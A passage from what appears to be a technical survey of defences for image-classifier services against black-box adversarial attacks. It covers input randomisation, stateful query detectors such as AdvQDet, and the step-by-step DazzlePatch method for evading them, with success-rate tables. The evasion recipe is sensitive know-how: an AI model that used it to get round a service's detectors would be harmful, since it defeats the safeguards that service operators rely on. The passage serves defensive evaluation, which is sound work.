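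Input randomisation changes each picture slightly at random before it reaches the classifier, which disrupts attacks that compare the answers to similar queries. Suppose an attacker needs to detect a difference of 0.02 between two pictures' scores, but the random changes shift each score with a standard deviation of 0.05. To make the difference twice as large as its random error, the attacker would have to send each picture about 50 times and average the scores.

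A stateful detector is good at catching this kind of repetition. Randomisation raises the number of queries an attacker needs, and detection makes the attacker spread them out, so an attacker who faces both needs more queries and also has to make them look different.

Randomisation offers less protection against an attacker who doesn't depend on small differences between the classifier's answers. Mahmood and colleagues left query attacks out of their tests because even slight noise may stop such attacks. They tested nine published defences against attackers who train a substitute model, in some cases on labels from the defended classifier. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% compared with no defence. Four of the nine used random transformations, so at least two of those four were among the seven.

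#### The 2026 tests

Ali and colleagues combined AdvQDet with random resized cropping, which cuts out a random part of each picture and enlarges it to the original size. They tested it against DazzlePatch, the attack they had designed to get past AdvQDet:

1. The attacker cuts out the centre of the target picture, for example 160 × 160 of its 224 × 224 pixels.
2. For each query, the attacker places this centre inside a different photograph, so that the borders never repeat.
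3. The attacker changes the centre with a version of Square that alters many squares at once, and averages the results over three borders.
4. After finding a wrong label, the attacker continues until the classifier is more confident in it.
5. Finally, the attacker restores the original border, which brings the whole picture back within the budget.

The unfamiliar borders make AdvQDet's encoder produce different outputs for the queries. Random noise did not work as a border because it had little effect on the encoder's output, and AdvQDet flagged 99.57% of the queries. Cropping removes much of the border, which exposes the part the queries share.

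The table shows the share of 200 ImageNet pictures on which the attack had succeeded after each number of runs. The attacker raised the budget when further runs stopped helping.

| Runs | L∞ budget | AdvQDet alone | AdvQDet with cropping | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 21.0% | 11.0% | 10.0 points |
| 5 | 0.05 | 34.5% | 20.0% | 14.5 points |
| 10 | 0.05 | 39.0% | 21.5% | 17.5 points |
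| 16 | 0.07 | 54.0% | 35.0% | 19.0 points |
| 22 | 0.09 | 75.5% | 49.0% | 26.5 points |

Cropping cut the success rate by up to 26.5 percentage points. The share of successes it prevented was highest at the start, at almost half, and fell to about a third after 22 runs. If the service empties its query store once a day and the attacker has to wait for that between runs, 22 runs take about three weeks.

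In the first run, cropping raised the share of queries that AdvQDet flagged from 40.55% to 55.90%. Cropping probably also made the remaining answers less useful, but the comparison does not include cropping without AdvQDet, so it cannot separate the two effects.

An attacker can also adapt to the combination. Ali and colleagues reduced the centre to 130 × 130 pixels, averaged over 20 borders instead of three, and raised the query limit from 700 to 5,000. The attack then succeeded on 17% of pictures in one run, up from 11%, and AdvQDet flagged only 16.87% of the queries.

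### Higher costs or a different attack

A special-purpose detector is easy to add because it works with any model and leaves the classifier unchanged. It also does not affect most honest customers. Chen and colleagues estimate that evading one such detector would raise the cost of an adversarial example from about $20 to $1,500. That increase may be enough to protect a service whose attackers gain little from each success.

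The detector's benefit depends on the attacker's next-best method, so it is much more useful against targeted attacks than untargeted ones. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could ignore the detector and use FGSM on a substitute model, which worked 73.8% of the time against Chen and colleagues' ordinary classifier and needed one query. For an attacker who needs a particular wrong label, a transfer attack worked only 18.8% of the time, and even the most effective targeted query attack would require about 97 accounts.

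An attacker can also keep using queries but change how the queries look. GWAD catches HopSkipJump but misses Square, and DazzlePatch gets past detectors that catch Square. In its first run against QPA, DazzlePatch succeeded on 34.5% of images, while QPA flagged 2.63% of its queries. Each new detector makes attackers do more work, but once a way around it is published, others can reuse it with little effort.

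General defences leave fewer such alternatives, but they reduce accuracy for everyone, protect only within the chosen budget and still fail on many pictures. They also change which attacks matter most. Against the adversarially trained Swin-L, transfer attacks from ordinary substitutes succeeded only about 1% of the time. Among the black-box attacks that Djilani and colleagues ran with ordinary substitutes or none, Square was the most successful, at 8.65%. Square has to query the service, and Blacklight, PIHA and AdvQDet all detect its standard version well. A stateful detector is therefore likely to add more protection to a robust classifier than to an ordinary one, where the attacker can switch to a transfer attack.
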